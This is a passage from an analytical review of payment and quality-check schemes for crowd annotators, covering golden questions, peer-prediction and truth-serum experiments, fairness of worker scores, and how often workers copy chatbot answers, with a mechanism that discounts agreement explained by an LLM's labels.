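For 45 of the annotators, the golden questions looked like the others. The other 45 got the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys. The table shows how often annotators chose the expected response on the seven ordinary pairs.

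| Type of golden question | Annotators who passed both | Annotators who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Tells the annotator what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that realistic golden questions are better at identifying good annotators, but their figures support this only weakly. With seven pairs per person, one answer changes a person's score by 14 points, so even the larger gap, 11 points, amounts to less than one answer. The two gaps differ by about 4 points. If the answers are independent, the standard error of that difference is at least 5 points, so chance could easily have produced it. The 11-point gap is better evidence that annotators who fail realistic golden questions also do worse on other items.

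The experiment doesn't show that golden questions make anybody work harder. Both groups could earn the same bonus, and no third group worked without golden questions for comparison. Liu and colleagues also chose ordinary pairs on which a reward model's confidence was at least 90 percent, so the results may not apply to the close calls that make up much of real preference labeling.

One attention check suggests another reason to prefer realistic questions. Its prompt asked how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, and the added sentence told annotators to select the response that explained how. An annotator who followed the main instruction, to choose the safer response, failed the check and lost the bonus.

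### Checking workers against their own answers

Most companies that check preference labels have an expert look at some of them. Liu and colleagues calculate how many labels the expert would have to inspect to tell a fully committed annotator from one who tosses a coin on 10 or 20 percent of the pairs. On three of the four datasets they studied, even the best possible test needs between 100 and 500 labels to reach a reasonable error rate. If a company assesses an annotator weekly and she produces 1,000 labels a week, the expert would have to redo a large part of her work.

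The problem with checking answers is that honest people often disagree. When opinion splits 80 to 20, an annotator who reads every pair matches a careful expert on only 68 percent of them, while one who flips a coin matches on 50 percent.

Repeating some pairs and comparing the annotator with herself, as Liu and colleagues propose, avoids this problem, because an unusual taste doesn't make her inconsistent. In their model, the chance of a match under either kind of check is

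(1 + cη) / 2

where η is the share of pairs she treats carefully and c measures how informative the check is. For checks against her own answers, c is 1 − δ, where δ is small if her preferences are stable. For checks against an expert, c is the average over all pairs of

4 × (p − ½) × (pₑ − ½)

where p is the probability that a careful annotator prefers the first response and pₑ is the probability that the expert does.

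Checking annotators against themselves is more informative whenever 1 − δ is larger than this average. In the example with the 80 to 20 split, c is 0.36 for expert checks. For repeated pairs, c is 0.98 if δ is 0.02, the value Liu and colleagues use in their simulations. The number of checks needed for a given precision is roughly proportional to 1/c², so the company would need about seven times as many expert checks. Repeated pairs are also cheaper, because the company pays only for a second ordinary label. Expert checks are better only if nearly all the pairs have a clear answer and the expert and the annotator agree on what it is.

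The comparison assumes that careless annotators answer at random, but a bonus based on consistency alone would give them a reason to follow a fixed rule instead, such as always choosing the longer response. A careful worker could be no more consistent than that and might be less so, since she may change her mind about a close call. Golden questions don't have this weakness, so the two kinds of check work better together.

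### When the worker is right and the test is wrong

Trusted answers contain mistakes, as the recheck of Humanity's Last Exam showed. Random mistakes mainly raise the bonus needed to make careful work worthwhile. If 10 percent of the gold labels on easy posts are wrong and half of the gold posts are abusive, a careful worker passes 82 percent of the checks instead of 90 percent, while someone who always answers "acceptable" still passes 50 percent, so the bonus has to exceed $1.25 instead of $1.

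Consistent mistakes are more harmful because workers can learn them. If the expert who made the gold labels doesn't understand a slang term, a moderator who does loses the bonus whenever she correctly flags an insult that uses it. She can protect her pay by answering as the expert would. The requester then gets labels that repeat the expert's mistake, while her rising score looks like an improvement. When a reward model picks the gold questions, its errors can have the same effect.

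Gold questions with preference labels also penalize people whose honest opinion differs from the majority's. Suppose 80 percent of careful readers prefer the response the company has marked as correct. If the bonus requires the right answer to two such questions, as in the Prolific experiment, 36 percent of careful and honest annotators will lose it. If 99 percent of readers agree, only 2 percent will lose it. Restricting the test to near-unanimous pairs protects most dissenters, but it can't show whether a worker also reads carefully when the choice is close, which is where her judgment adds the most.

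Some tasks don't have even near-unanimous questions. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of a restaurant visit, where each customer reports on her own experience and nobody else knows the right answer.

A worker who cheats can be hard to tell from one who honestly disagrees. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, and who wrote that people "tried to cheat and scam the system" and then complained about being removed without pay. Some of those people may well have cheated. But a company that keeps its test items secret can't show a rejected worker which answers counted against her, so she can't argue that the gold label was wrong or that she honestly preferred the other response.

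## Do these payments change how real workers behave?

The theorems describe workers who understand the payment and respond to it. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 payment rules for answers that nobody can check, and found that only a few had been tested on people. He calls the evidence that these rules make people more truthful "limited and generally weak". He also argues that researchers should compare the rules with flat pay, because requesters without ground truth would otherwise use it.

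Many of the studies don't separate whether workers understand the payment, whether it makes them work harder, and whether their labels become more accurate. One can happen without the others. Workers may understand a payment and use that understanding to cheat, or they may try harder at a task too difficult for the effort to help.

### Understanding a payment well enough to cheat

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. They recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's make up 20 percent of the candies in one type and 70 percent in the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, so he pays the children according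 to what they all claim.

Seventy-nine percent of the workers who attempted a quiz on the rules passed. In all, 1,988 people played 861 games. Under the peer payments, groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. They couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round. Everybody earned $1 plus their average reward per round.

| Payment per round | Average if all are honest | If all make the same claim | What happened |
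|---|---|---|---|
| Peer payment, 3 players | $0.91 | $1.50 for "M&M's", $1.20 for "gummy bears" | About 46% of games settled on "M&M's" |
| Peer payment, 3 players | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% of games settled on "gummy bears" |
| Peer payment, 4 players | about $0.90 | $0.80 for either, and not an equilibrium | No game settled on honesty |
| Peer payment, 4 players | $0.50 | $0.15 | No game settled on honesty |
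| Flat pay, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest in every round |

Under the first two rules, fewer than 5 or 6 percent of games ended with everybody honest. When both false agreements paid the same, players preferred "gummy bears", the slightly more common candy, and some said afterward that they had coordinated on it deliberately. The four-player rules made such agreements unattractive or hard to find, which stopped most groups from reaching them but didn't make the players honest.

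These players understood the payment, and it made them less honest than flat pay did. The result is a serious warning about payments that compare reports on a single item, but it is weaker evidence about effort, because the candy appeared on the screen and reporting it took no work. A moderator on flat pay can save 2 cents by not looking at a post, whereas these players could save nothing by not looking. The flat-pay group also played alone and never saw anybody else's claims, so the payment was not the only difference between the groups. A flat-pay group that saw the others' claims would have helped isolate the effect of the payment. Gao and colleagues also didn't test payments based on many questions, which give a score of zero to workers who all give the same answer.

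*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) objects that a repeated game is far from normal crowd work. This objection is fair for workers who label a few items and leave, but weaker for moderators who work on the same contract for months.

Other payments are harder to understand. When Faltings and colleagues used a simplified Bayesian truth serum for a counting task, 78 percent of workers found the instructions clear, compared with 95 percent under simpler payments. The share who found the task difficult rose from 9 to 28.5 percent, although the task was the same.

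### The promise that honesty pays

To get around this difficulty, Prelec suggested leaving out the formula and just assuring people that they will earn the most by being truthful. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. He points out that researchers have tested it much more thoroughly than any of the payment rules, and concludes that it improves accuracy slightly but reliably. The assurance isn't strictly true, since honesty pays best only if other people are honest too and the theory's assumptions hold.

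In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times and report the results. Each worker received 5 cents, plus a cent for each head they reported. The 2,032 workers in the control group heard nothing about honesty. Another 1,822 read that an algorithm developed by MIT researchers would measure how truthful they were, and that the top third would earn an extra 50 cents. They didn't see their scores while answering.

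The control group reported tails 43 percent of the time, and the group given the message did so 47 percent of the time. Honest workers would have reported tails 50 percent of the time on average. If nobody reported heads as tails, workers falsely reported heads for 14 percent of their tails without the message and 6 percent with it.

The payment formula itself gave workers little reason to be more honest. One person's coin flip reveals nothing about anybody else's, so by Zhang and Chen's theorem no payment based on other people's reports can make honesty strictly best. Frank and colleagues found that workers who reported more heads also expected more heads from others. The researchers take this as support for the theory behind the truth serum, but people who lie and expect others to lie would show the same pattern.

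In a second experiment, 3,007 workers rolled a die five times and earned a cent for each point they reported. One group got the message, another got the message and saw a running truth-serum score beside each option, and a third got neither. Both groups that got the message reported rolls that looked more honest than the control group's. Showing the scores made no significant difference to the individual rolls, although it changed the distribution of workers' totals. Frank and colleagues also ran control groups with flat pay raised to match the expected bonus, and these workers were no more honest, so extra money alone doesn't explain the result. They concede that the message may have worked only through the threat of an algorithm that measures honesty.

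Their third experiment let 1,904 workers choose their own reward, from 10 cents to $1, for answering 20 questions about state capitals. Workers who had read the message were less likely to ask for the full dollar. The message changed their answers, but because there is no correct price to compare those answers with, the experiment does not show that the message made them more truthful.

Researchers could separate the effect of the promise from that of the formula by adding a control group that reads the same message and has the same chance of a bonus, but is paid by lottery. Workers would have to see scores as they go, with real scores in the formula group and random ones in the control group. If they saw no scores until the end, both groups would read the same screens and any difference in their answers would be chance, so a one-off test can't show that the formula works. A further group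 could see real scores without any promise.

Weaver and Prelec (2013) came closest to that last condition. They asked people which brand names, scientific terms and other items they recognized, and a third of the items did not exist. In some of their experiments they paid participants for every item they claimed to recognize, which led people on flat pay to claim more invented ones. Promising participants that honesty would pay removed nearly all of that increase. In one experiment they made no promise and only showed participants their truth-serum scores after each question, and participants claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. Lehmann counts this as weak evidence that people respond to the scores themselves.

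Many of these studies also changed the payment they meant to test by giving a fixed prize to the top scorers. Lehmann objects that this distorts the incentives, as it can in the moderation task. Suppose a large, honest crowd labels one hard post under the truth serum, and the top-scoring third win a prize, with ties broken at random. A worker who sees abuse knows that the post is acceptable with probability 63 percent, in which case the top scores go to people who answered "acceptable". She has an 18 percent chance of a prize if she answers honestly, and a 30 percent chance if she copies the label and prediction of somebody who saw no abuse. Adding up scores over many posts reduces the problem, but Frank and colleagues' workers reported only five flips or rolls.

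### The newest test went the wrong way

*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data. They asked 877 people on Prolific how much they agreed with ten statements that many people would be embarrassed to endorse, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. Everyone earned £1. Two of the three groups also read the message about a truth-telling algorithm and could earn up to another £1 for scores in the top half. One of these two groups received the first part of its bonus midway, to make the promise more believable.

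The average total was 25.0 on flat pay and about 23 in both groups with the message, although Neville and Williams had expected the message to make people admit to more agreement. The early bonus made no difference. All three groups predicted other people's answers, so the work of predicting can't explain the gap.

The message may have made people more anxious to give acceptable answers, or it may have made them reconsider and honestly reject a statement they would otherwise have accepted. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody knows what the participants really believed. It does show that the promise can move answers in a direction the researchers didn't predict. On a quiz, 96 percent of one group and 76 percent of the other knew that the top half would earn a bonus, but this doesn't show that they understood how the score worked.

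Experience may matter too. Lehmann describes a 2010 study by Barrage and Lee in which students voted on donations to a public good. When the donations were hypothetical, 81 percent voted in favor, but only 40 percent did when they were real. Promising that honesty would pay lowered the hypothetical figure to 66 percent, but it worked only on women and on people without experience of such studies. A requester therefore can't count on the promise working as well with professional moderators who see it every week.

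### Do workers put in more effort?

The coin-flip and candy tasks don't show whether a moderator will make the effort to judge a post carefully. The most direct evidence on effort comes from a 2022 experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann describes. Participants saw two boxes of blue and yellow marbles and had to guess which was the "true" one. Before guessing, they could do an extra, unpaid task to draw a marble from the true box.

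The researchers paid one group for correct guesses, another a flat amount, and a third through bets whose value depended on what other participants chose. They explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was best. People paid for correct guesses did the extra task most often, people on flat pay did it least often, and the betting group fell in between. Lehmann worked out from the published results that the extra task also made guesses more accurate. The experiment therefore connects a peer-based payment to effort and effort to accuracy, and no hint about honesty can explain the result. But the marble task had no shortcut like looking for swear words, so the experiment can't show what workers do when one is available.

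A 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues, also described by Lehmann, gave 1,284 people on Prolific ten forecasting tasks. Some earned more for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent records. They were more accurate than people on flat pay and about as accurate as people paid by the actual outcomes. They also spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as the people paid by outcomes. This is encouraging for a requester who has a few experts she trusts. But the researchers recruited the superforecasters separately and paid them for accuracy, so participants had good reason to treat their forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. The experiment therefore doesn't test payments based on ordinary workers' answers.

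In Neville and Williams's survey, one group that received the message spent longer on the first part than the flat-pay group, but total times did not differ significantly. Time is a rough measure of effort, since a worker can leave a page open while doing something else.

### Do labels become more accurate?

Several studies on Mechanical Turk suggest that tying pay to answers can improve crowd work. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 schemes for a task in which workers classified a website's content. The schemes included bonuses for accuracy, penalties for disagreeing with other workers, reminders to do the right thing and a personal appeal with a photograph. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), the social and psychological schemes had no measurable effect. The two schemes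 that worked best were the penalties for disagreement and the "Bayesian truth serum". Workers in this study read a description of the truth serum, so the result does not show that its formula caused the improvement.

Faltings and colleagues summarize two other studies. In 2011, Harris had workers rate how well resumes fitted a job, and found that bonuses for agreeing with a human resources expert improved accuracy more than penalties did. In 2013, Huang and Fu had workers count the nouns in a list of 30 English words, and found that a bonus for matching another randomly chosen worker raised accuracy more than a bonus based on trusted answers did.

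Raising pay without tying it to the answers seems to have less effect. Frank and colleagues cite earlier research in which higher pay led crowd workers to do more work but not better work.

Faltings and colleagues point out that agreement bonuses are easier to use when, as in these studies, no answer is much more likely than the others. Moderators, however, know in advance that most posts are acceptable. To see how such an expectation affects workers, the researchers asked them to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The right answer was 34, but the researchers told some workers that previous images contained 60 devices on average.

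Under flat pay, workers earned 5 cents. The other schemes paid 1 cent plus a bonus. One gave the bonus for a "reasonable" count, and another gave it for coming within one of another worker's count. The third used the peer truth serum, which pays more for matches on less expected answers. Its workers earned an extra cent for a match near the stated average and 6 cents for a match anywhere else. The table shows how far each group's average count was from the true count.

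| Payment | No hint | False hint of 60 | Correct hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 5 cents | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable" count | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Bonus for matching | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer truth serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Simplified Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

With the false hint, the peer truth serum reduced the error by about 85 percent compared with flat pay, a statistically significant difference. But Faltings and colleagues launched each treatment in two batches instead of assigning workers at random, so the groups may have differed. A separate group paid a flat rate of only 1 cent had an error of 2.84 with the false hint, half that of the group paid 5 cents, which suggests that some of the differences are due to chance.

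The instructions also gave workers a reason to doubt the hint before looking at the picture, because they said that answers far from 60 pay six times as much. When the hint was correct, the same instructions didn't lead workers away from it, which is reassuring, but hiding the bonus rates would make a better test. The table also reports the error of the group's average, in which individual mistakes can cancel out, but a requester who buys one or two labels per item needs to know how accurate each worker is.

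Radanovic and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, tested a later version that uses workers' reports on other items to estimate how common each answer is. Students in an artificial intelligence course at the Swiss university EPFL used the correct solutions to grade each other's quizzes for bonus points. The researchers rotated the reward schemes among three groups of students over three quizzes. Teaching assistants' grades for the same work provided a standard for accuracy.

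The first two quizzes showed no significant differences. For the third, the researchers raised the number of partial solutions per student from 4 to 10. The 16 students under the peer truth serum made errors in 6.9 percent of their grades, compared with 10.5 percent for the 16 students paid for simple agreement and 12.0 percent for the 14 on a fixed reward.

This is one of the few tests in which people did a real grading job under a payment across many questions. The difference would be useful if it held up, but the evidence for it is thin. The p-values are 0.026 and 0.050, and neither would stay below the usual 0.05 threshold after a standard correction for comparing three groups. Participation was voluntary, and with about 15 students per scheme, a few careful graders could account for the gap. Rotating the schemes would have balanced such differences if all three quizzes had counted equally,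 but the result comes from the third quiz alone.

Lehmann also mentions a 2023 study by Timko and colleagues, who used a related payment to collect information that online workers reported about themselves. The payment improved the data slightly but significantly. The researchers checked comprehension, but Lehmann doubts that participants understood the payment itself.

### Do the scores rank workers fairly?

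A payment can motivate people on average and still be unfair to individuals. In a simulation using air pollution data from 116 places in Strasbourg, Radanovic and colleagues show how large the differences between individuals can be. The sensor at each place represents a worker who labels the pollution as low, medium, high or extra high every hour for four weeks.

When the sensors stayed in one place and all reported honestly, their average scores ranged from about 0 to 60, with a median of 3.7. A sensor reporting at random could average as much as 26.8, higher than at least three-quarters of the honest sensors. When the researchers moved the sensors to new places at random every hour, every honest sensor averaged more (4.1 to 12.9) than any random one (at most 3.7).

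Moderators face the same problem if some of them get harder posts. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, a careful worker scores 0.205 per easy post and 0.051 per hard one. If two equally careful workers label 100 posts each, one easy batch and one hard, the worker with the hard batch will rank lower about 95 percent of the time. The requester should therefore rotate the posts or compare workers only with others who had similar ones, especially if she uses the scores to decide whom to keep.

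In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes simulated several payments on three million grades that students gave each other on edX, an online course platform. They looked at how much scores vary, because high variation is unfair to honest graders, deters people who dislike risk and makes it harder to learn from the payment. Scores varied least under correlated agreement.

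Scores may also help identify skilled people. Lehmann describes a 2021 study that used five peer-based scores to rank forecasters in old datasets. Combining only the forecasts of the top tenth slightly improved accuracy in many of the datasets. But he points out that these forecasters were never paid by the scores, so such simulations can test whether the scores are fair to honest people but not whether paying by them would make people honest.

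In a study of energy prices, he also found that the truth serum would have scored a middle forecast below both a lower and a higher one, a ranking that no outcome could justify. An expert who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11 to 25 percent, or by 51 percent or more, would have earned a high score, while one who predicted 26 to 50 percent would have earned a negative score.

Even accurate scores can work against some people. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* warns that payments for effort may disadvantage workers with little time, few resources or little familiarity with the task. A moderator who is new to a platform's slang may earn less than her colleagues for the same effort.

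### Who uses these payments?

The documented uses are mostly research projects. Psychologists have used the truth serum to ask colleagues about questionable research practices, and criminologists have used it to ask about drunk driving. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025), a study of how people judge algorithmic decisions, paid a $5 "Honesty bonus" to the 10 percent of participants with the highest truth-serum scores. For a question answered with a number rather than a choice, it instead paid a bonus for detailed and persuasive explanations.

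Some applications use the formula without the payment. Lehmann describes a 2010 study that forecast the adoption of new drugs by combining physicians' predictions with the truth serum, without paying the physicians for truthful answers.

None of this shows how common such payments are in commercial labeling. A company that scored its workers against each other would have little reason to publish the formula, and workers might see only a bonus or a quality rating. Lehmann advises businesses not to adopt these payments yet. A requester who wants to try one could randomly assign some of her workers to it and keep the rest on flat pay with the same average earnings, then have an expert check a random sample of labels from both groups.

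## What happens when workers answer with a language model?

A moderator can paste a post into a chatbot and submit the label it returns. Like looking for swear words, this takes almost no effort, and many workers can get the same answer by doing it. But a chatbot works on nearly any task, and its answers are often right.

Suppose a chatbot labels 80 percent of easy posts correctly, for abusive and acceptable posts alike, and gives everyone the same answer about the same post. Two workers who copy it match on every shared post, but only 56 percent of the time when their labels on different posts are compared. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule subtracts the second rate from the first, so each worker scores 0.44, more than twice the 0.205 that careful workers score. Subtracting chance agreement removes the reward for always giving one label, but workers can still gain by copying labels that vary with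 the posts.

A worker can make a larger profit by copying a language model's answer than by looking at the post, even when everyone else is careful. The copier scores 0.154, which earns 3.1 cents a post at 20 cents a point, for almost no work. A careful worker keeps 2.1 cents after the cost of looking. Looking is more profitable only when the requester pays more than 39 cents a point.

Trusted answers become less effective too. If the requester checks 5 percent of the easy posts and half of the checked posts are abusive, a $1 bonus is enough to deter workers who always answer "acceptable". Workers who copy a chatbot's answers pass 80 percent of these checks, so deterring them takes a bonus of more than $4. On hard posts, careful workers are right 70 percent of the time. If the chatbot does better than that, a bonus for correct labels gives workers a reason to copy it. Asking the same question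 twice doesn't help, since a copier can give the same answer both times.

### How many workers use chatbots?

In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West published *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, an early estimate of how often crowd workers use a language model. They paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize abstracts of medical papers. They trained software to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people had written for an earlier study, then ran it on the 46 new summaries. Their estimate is a range because it depends on how confident the software had to be to label a summary as ChatGPT's. The sample was small, and they had deliberately chosen a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot.

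A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task on Prolific. In 2025, *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared participants' keystrokes with the length of their answers to see whether they could have typed them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and flagged people who repeatedly pasted outside text or admitted to using AI. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had the most direct evidence, because they matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 volunteers with records of 712,930 submissions to Prolific studies.

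| Source | Platform | Date of the work | Estimated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk | June 2023 | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific | July 2023 | 33–35% of summaries |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific | May–July 2025 | about 9% of participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | July–August 2025 | 8% of participants |
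| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk | July–August 2025 | 84% of participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | December 2022–February 2026 | 1% of submissions |

The platform and the task matter a great deal. The low figure from Sehgal and colleagues also covers every kind of study, while the summary task made copying easy. Sixty-eight percent of their volunteers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 5 percent of them accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of the volunteers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see, or lower, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

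About half of the assisted submissions in the study involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so copying is not limited to written text. Workers also had little to lose by copying, because researchers paid for 99.6 percent of the assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions visibly prohibited AI and the researchers had made a payment decision.

Requesters can make copying harder. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked Prolific workers not to use chatbots and showed them the text as an image, estimated use fell from 28 to 16 percent. But workers who can't copy may still not put in any effort. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for one group on Mechanical Turk, and 29 percent of that group gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. They estimated that at least another quarter may have used a chatbot anyway.

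### Dismissed for using AI to train AI

These measurements come from research platforms, but contractors do much of the work on chatbots. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had hired two of the people Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes experts when it confirms that they used AI to complete a task. The article doesn't establish how common the practice is, though one contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught.

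Some contractors review other contractors' work. One document tells them not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of chatbots and unusually fast work. The document also tells them not to explain their suspicions to the people they review, who could use the explanation to hide their AI use better.

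Speed may be a poor clue that a worker used a language model. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the participants they flagged took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Writing style helps only if the worker has to write. When the task is to choose between two responses, workers submit a single letter whether they read both or copied a chatbot's choice.

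A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, a worker who always picks the worse response would score below zero if her colleagues are honest, but a payment based on mutual information would reward her as much as an honest worker.

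### Paying only for what the chatbot leaves out

The requester can ask a chatbot for labels too. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use such labels to adapt the correlated agreement mechanism, so that workers score only for agreement that the chatbot's answers don't explain. For two labels, it works as follows:

1. The requester has a chatbot label the posts, or a sample of them, and groups the posts by its answer.
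2. For each of these posts that a worker labeled, she picks a random colleague who labeled it too. The worker gains a point if their labels match.
3. She picks a random post from the same group that the colleague labeled. The worker loses a point if her label for the first post matches the colleague's label for this one.
4. She averages the worker's points within each group, then combines the averages according to each group's share of all posts.

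When there are more than two possible labels, the requester still counts two labels as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance, but she now checks this separately for each group.

If the workers' chatbot gives the requester the same answers, copiers score zero because they give every post in a group the same label. Careful workers still score above zero because they agree on which posts within a group are abusive. Half of the easy posts that the chatbot flags are abusive, and careful workers score 0.32 on the flagged group by telling them apart. They score only 0.07 on the unflagged group, where 6 percent of posts are abusive. Their overall average is 0.151, so a point has to be worth a little more than 13 cents to cover the effort of looking.

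The average score of honest workers is half of the conditional mutual information between their impressions:

I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) = Σ P(z) Σ |P(x, y | z) − P(x | z)P(y | z)|

Here Xᵢ and Xⱼ are two workers' impressions after looking carefully, and Z is the label the requester gets from a chatbot. This is the earlier measure of mutual information, calculated separately for each chatbot label z and then averaged, weighted by how often the chatbot gives that label.

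### What the requester has to assume

Real chatbots can give different answers to the same question, and workers may use a different model from the requester's. In either case, the labels she gets from her own model only partly predict the ones workers copy. Zhang and colleagues prove a strong guarantee for good predictions and a weaker one for poorer predictions.

The strong guarantee is that no way of combining a chatbot's answer with a worker's own impression can beat honest work by more than a small margin. It depends on two assumptions. First, once the requester knows her own chatbot's label, the label from a worker's chatbot must reveal almost nothing more about the truth. Second, once she knows both her chatbot's label and the truth, the labels from two workers' chatbots must be almost unrelated.

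If they fail, workers may gain by looking at a post and then answering "abusive" whenever either they or the chatbot would flag it. Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies unrealistic, since a worker who has already looked saves nothing by consulting a chatbot. The weaker guarantee therefore covers only workers who report honestly on some posts and copy or guess on the rest. It requires that

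I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) > I(Zᵢ; Zⱼ | Z) and I(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) > I(Zᵢ; Xⱼ | Z)

where Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the labels that the two workers could copy. In other words, two careful workers must still have more in common than two copiers, or a copier and a careful worker, after the requester accounts for her own chatbot's answers.

The weaker condition can fail on difficult items. Suppose the requester and each worker query the chatbot separately, and it departs from its usual answer in 5 percent of queries. On easy posts, two copiers score 0.075 and two careful workers score 0.162, so the condition holds. If the chatbot's usual answer is right on only 60 percent of hard posts, copiers score 0.077 there and careful workers score 0.050. Copying pays better again, even though the chatbot is less accurate than the careful workers.

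### Finding simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions on two sets of human labels. In one, five Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether each of 3,459 social media comments was hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, Prolific workers had made 10,461 comparisons between chatbot responses. The researchers had five language models label the same items three times each, to stand in for the requester's chatbot and two workers' chatbots.

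The strong assumptions failed. Even when all three sets of labels came from one model, the copies still had something in common with each other and with people's labels. The weaker condition generally held if the requester used the same model as the copiers. On the preference comparisons, GPT-4's labels had more in common with an expert's than two experts' labels had with each other, but the order reversed after the researchers accounted for a separate set of GPT-4 answers.

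They then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20 percent copied GPT-4 on every item, up to 20 percent answered at random, and up to 20 percent nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Labels | Output agreement | Dawid–Skene | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on GPT-4 |
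|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Conditioning helped a lot on preferences and very little on the comments. It also made bad results less likely. In the worst tenth of the preference trials, the ordinary score's AUC was 0.43 or lower, so cheaters tended to rank above the original workers. For the conditioned score, that cutoff was 0.77. Chatbot labels for half the items were usually enough to beat the ordinary score. A requester who doesn't know which model workers use can calculate a score for each likely model and take the lowest.

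These simulated cheaters were much simpler than real ones. They copied one model on every item, whereas real workers might switch models or copy only when tired. The test also treated all the original workers as careful, though some of them may have cheated. Nobody was paid based on the scores, so the test shows that the method can help find copiers, but not that it would persuade workers to read the items.

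The models are also old. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small models that anyone can download. As chatbots improve, workers have less to add. On easy posts, the careful workers' score of 0.151 falls to 0.055 if the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time and to 0.012 if it is right 99 percent of the time. A point would then have to be worth more than $1.60. Zhang and colleagues add that if models become much better than people, any remaining agreement among workers may come from shared mistakes.

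### Why not accept the chatbot's label?

Requesters may get better answers when workers use a chatbot. In the 2023 Prolific study, the summaries that looked machine-written were much more alike than the others, but they kept 40 percent of the essential keywords, compared with 31 percent. The participants whose keystrokes revealed chatbot use in 2025 also outperformed the rest. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, some of whom argued that whether copying matters depends on the task.

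For tasks with written rules, the evidence favors recent models over ordinary crowd workers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, completed 14 classification tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes. Thirteen models and 165 crowd workers completed the same tasks using the same instructions.

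On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the models averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. The exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest model and one of the five that Zhang and colleagues had used. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same 12 models reached 0.29 to 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did on both sets. The students had no training or practice on the tasks, so an experienced team might have set a higher standard.

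A requester who needs accurate labels of this kind is still worse off when workers secretly copy a chatbot's answers. The majority vote of three careful workers on an easy post is right 97.2 percent of the time, but if all three copy the same chatbot, the vote is right 80 percent of the time, no more often than a single copied answer. The requester then pays 15 cents for an answer she could have got directly from the chatbot, and she may mistake the workers' agreement for strong evidence. If she runs the chatbot herself, she can count its answer once and spend the rest of the money on people who check it.

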